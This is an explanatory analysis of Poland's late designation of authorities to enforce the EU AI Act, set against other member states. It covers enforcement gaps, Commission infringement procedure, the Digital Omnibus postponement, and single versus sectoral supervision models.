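Suppose that in September 2025 a Polish call centre used software that judged from employees' voices whether they were bored or angry. Emotion recognition at work has been illegal since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, and the Act exempts only medical and safety uses. Whether or not Poland had an AI authority, the company had to stop using the software and make sure that staff who worked with AI had basic training. The training duty already applied in summer 2025, according to Polskie Radio.

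Other Polish bodies could have acted under other laws. Recordings of identifiable employees are personal data, so the data protection authority could have ordered the company to stop and fined it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. The labour inspectorate could have checked whether the company respected the Labour Code's limits on monitoring staff. An employee could also have gone to a labour court and relied directly on the AI Act's ban.

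But nobody in Poland could open a case under the AI Act or impose its higher fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The company that sold the software also faced much less legal risk than the call centre, because a data protection case would mainly concern the employer that collected the recordings. The AI Act bans selling such a system as well as using it, but with nobody to enforce that ban, the supplier could have gone on selling to other employers.

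Data protection law would probably have been enough to stop this employer. It is a weaker substitute for some other bans, such as the one on harmful manipulation, because a system can manipulate people without handling much personal data.

Poland had no single point of contact until August 2026, so a foreign authority with evidence against a Polish supplier had to work out for itself which Polish office to contact.

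If the call centre was still using the software on 28 October 2026, KRiBSI could act against it. A fine for use that had ended earlier would be easier to challenge. The ban and the maximum fine were already in EU law in September 2025, but no Polish body had the power to impose that fine.

### What the European Commission could do about it

The European Commission warned on its page *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* that it might open a formal infringement procedure against states that missed the deadline. Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out the procedure, and EU Reporter's *Commission adopts monthly infringements package* lists its three stages as a letter of formal notice, a reasoned opinion and referral to the Court of Justice. The state normally has two months to answer the letter and another two to comply with the opinion.

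If the Court finds a breach, it only declares the breach in its first judgment. The European Commission has to bring a second case, under Article 260, before the Court can order the state to pay a lump sum or a regular penalty.

Under Article 260(3), the European Commission can seek financial penalties sooner, in its first court case against a state, but only if the state has failed to notify the measures that write a directive into national law. The duty to name AI authorities comes from a regulation, so this faster route does not apply, which made a fine for late designation very unlikely from the start.

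The Court also judges a state by its position when the time limit in the reasoned opinion runs out. To win a case over Poland's missing designation, the European Commission would have had to send its opinion by about 11 June 2026, the day the Sejm first passed the bill.

A Spanish case shows how unlikely that was. Spain failed to submit a nature conservation report by 31 July 2025, two days before the AI Act's deadline. The European Commission sent it a letter in January 2026 and a reasoned opinion on 8 July, according to the Commission's *July infringements package* (2026). At the same pace, Poland would have had until September to comply, and its designation took effect in August.

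As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have opened a case against Poland or any other Member State over naming AI authorities. Such a case is hard to rule out completely, because the Commission's press packages present only its key decisions and the rest appear in a register.

The Commission can move quickly when a state misses a deadline for a directive. In March 2026 it sent letters over rules on investors' access to company information, 76 days after the 10 January deadline for states to adopt them, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission opens infringement procedures against member states* (2026) reports. It has been far slower over missing authorities under another regulation, on deforestation. States had to name those authorities by 30 December 2023, but the Commission sent letters to Poland, Bulgaria, Greece and Malta only in November 2026, according to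 EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). The EU had meanwhile postponed that regulation's main duties, as it later did with the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems.

In June 2025 the European Commission wrote to the Member States to remind them what the AI Act required them to notify by 2 August, and named two officials who could answer questions. Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's digital affairs minister, said that summer he was not worried about EU action, because many other states were still finalising their rules, Polskie Radio reported. He seems to have judged the risk correctly. A case against every late state would have involved much of the EU, and by November the Commission was itself proposing to postpone part of the AI Act.

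### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus did not change the designation deadline, so it did not excuse the states that missed it. Their delays did help justify the proposal, though. According to interface, the consultations behind it had identified delays in naming authorities as one of the obstacles to applying the AI Act.

Its main effect was to postpone the rules on high-risk systems. The European Commission had proposed that they start once technical standards were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Two committees of the European Parliament voted 101 to 9 for a position that would make those dates fixed, TVP Info reported in March 2026.

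Under the original calendar, many high-risk rules would have started 87 days before KRiBSI could fine anyone. Moving them to December 2027 gives KRiBSI 400 days to prepare between gaining that power and the rules taking effect. The postponement also helps manufacturers that need an outside organisation to certify their systems, because Poland must first approve such organisations and had no notifying authority to do so until August 2026.

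The postponement therefore removed much of the harm that Poland's delay could have done, but Poland cannot take credit for that. When the government sent the bill to the Sejm in April 2026, negotiations on the Omnibus were still under way and August 2026 was still the legal date.

The Omnibus did not help people affected by the existing bans. It also did not prevent an 87-day gap before KRiBSI could enforce the transparency rules that started on 2 August 2026. These rules require chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine and deepfakes to carry a label.

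The Omnibus also added a ninth ban, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to the European Commission, this ban takes effect in December 2026. It is the only one of the nine that Poland can enforce from the day it takes effect.

### How many states were late

Most EU member states missed the deadline. The study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that, in the week before the deadline, 13 states had not announced their authorities and 21 had not submitted an implementing law. Poland was among the 21 because its bill was still with the government.

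In early 2026 interface made a later count using tracking data from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In March, Marcelin counted the entries on the European Commission's list of contact points. In June, the research firm Cullen International surveyed 21 states for *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026), and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, updated its overview of all 27.

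| Date | Source | Result | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* | 14 states with public plans, 13 without | Public plan |
| Early 2026 | interface | 9 designated, 10 pending, 8 with nothing public | Pending |
| March 2026 | Marcelin | 8 of 27 contact points listed | Not listed |
| April 2026 | European Commission | 8 listed, 3 of them awaiting final adoption | Not listed |
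| June 2026 | Cullen International | 4 of 21 states with a national AI law in force | Bill |
| 17 June 2026 | Future of Life Institute | 9 clear, 12 partly clear, 6 unclear | Partly clear |

The figures differ mainly because the sources count different things. Cullen International counted national AI laws, so it left out Ireland, which had named its authorities in a statutory instrument. The Future of Life Institute called a state "clear" only if it had both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. Spain has had a supervisory agency since 2023 but was rated only partly clear because its notifying authority had only been proposed.

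The official list is the least reliable guide to what had happened in each country. Of the eight states it included in April, only five were among the nine that the institute called clear in June: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania and Slovenia. The other three were Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain, where the process was unfinished. The list had no entry for Denmark, Finland, Hungary or Malta, although all four had named authorities at home. Slovenia's entry was still marked as awaiting final adoption five months after its law came into force.

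Even a state that named its authorities on time may have gaps in supervision. Denmark's law naming its authorities came into force on 2 August 2025, the day of the deadline. A year later, Denmark still had not decided who would supervise the new transparency rules, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The previous government had sent parliament a bill on AI supervision, but it lapsed with the March 2026 election. The head of Denmark's data ethics council objected that someone who spotted an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. Poland had no working enforcement at the time either, but it had a published law and a start date.

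Germany's law came into force on 29 July 2026, and Poland's designation followed 13 days later. Adding these two states to the institute's nine makes at least eleven, so Poland was eleventh at best. It was well behind Italy, whose law came into force in October 2025, and Finland, whose law followed in January 2026. But six states had still not named any authority in June, when the Sejm first passed Poland's bill.

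### Did the new institution cause the delay?

Poland is the only state to set up a new institution as its sole market surveillance authority, according to interface. Several states that relied on existing regulators were just as late or later, so creating a new institution may not explain Poland's delay.

| State | Who supervises AI systems | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | One new body, KRiBSI | Designation in force since 11 August 2026 |
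| Lithuania | One existing body, the communications regulator | Designated by early 2026 |
| Spain | Seven bodies, including an AI agency set up in 2023 | Draft law pending in June 2026 |
| Ireland | 13 existing bodies, with a new office to coordinate them | Bodies designated by September 2025 |
| Germany | Mainly the Federal Network Agency, an existing regulator | Law in force since 29 July 2026 |
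| France | 14 existing bodies, coordinated by the consumer protection directorate | Proposal pending in June 2026 |

Sources disagree on some details. The Future of Life Institute counts 15 Irish bodies, and Euronews (2025) also reported "some 15". The institute describes Cyprus as centralised, with its communications commissioner in every role, but interface names only Lithuania and Poland as states with a single authority.

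Germany, the most useful comparison, gave the main role to a large regulator that already had staff and offices, yet its law came into force 361 days after the deadline, compared with 374 days for Poland's designation. Luxembourg chose its data protection authority and had a bill in parliament by December 2024, but the bill was still a draft in June 2026. Belgium's governing parties had settled on the telecoms regulator, but the regulator was also still waiting to be appointed.

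Spain, by contrast, created its new agency two years before the deadline but still had not finished naming its authorities, because it needed a law to divide the work among the agency and other bodies.

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* attributes the delays to disputes over which office gets which powers, as in France; slow legislation, as in Luxembourg; and domestic politics, as in Germany, which held an early election in 2025. Any of these can delay even a state that creates no new institution.

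Poland's choice to create a new institution did cause delay, but mostly after the deadline, when the ministries argued over KRiBSI's office and budget. KRiBSI then needed a chair, members and staff, and it could not issue fines until 78 days after it was designated. An existing regulator would also have needed AI specialists, but it would already have had a head and a working administration.

The type of legal act probably also mattered. Ireland used a statutory instrument and Hungary a government decree, so neither had to go through the full parliamentary process. Poland's Constitution did not allow this for a body that can inspect and fine companies.

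### One authority or many

The main argument for a single authority, which the Polish government used, is that AI experts are scarce. A single authority can also interpret the AI Act the same way for a bank and a hospital, and people know where to send complaints. When Germany's upper house cleared the way for the German law, the TÜV-Verband, which represents technical inspection companies, issued its *KI-MIG* statement. It welcomed the concentration of supervision in the Federal Network Agency but called for the agency to build up its capacity quickly.

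The argument against a general AI regulator is that it may not know enough about the fields in which people use AI. Drawing on research into financial supervision, interface sees this as the main risk of the Polish model. A machine learning expert can test whether a diagnostic tool is accurate, but may not know which errors are dangerous for patients.

The law firm CMS argues in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that AI is so closely tied to ordinary products and services that no single authority can supervise it in every case. In its view, the body that already checks a regulated product should also check any AI the product contains.

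The AI Act supports CMS on this point, at least for high-risk systems. Under the Act, existing product authorities will usually supervise AI in the products they already check. A separate authority may also be responsible for high-risk systems in banks or law enforcement, as Marcelin notes, so complete centralisation was never really possible.

The Polish model makes good sense for the rules now in force. Chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition are used in every industry, and no sectoral regulator is the obvious one to oversee them. The model will be harder to defend when the rules on medical devices and machinery start to apply, because none of the four regulators that choose members of KRiBSI works in health or transport.

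A single authority also concentrates the risk of failure. If KRiBSI lacks a quorum, Poland can't fine anyone under the AI Act, whereas an Irish regulator with the same problem would delay cases only in its own sector.

Ireland plans to separate coordination from enforcement, which Poland has combined. Its new AI office is to be the single point of contact and to lend technical experts to the 13 regulators, which keep the power to enforce. This should meet much of the concern about scarce experts while leaving medical devices with the people who know them. However, the 13 regulators may interpret the same law differently, and the office will have no market surveillance powers to overrule them.
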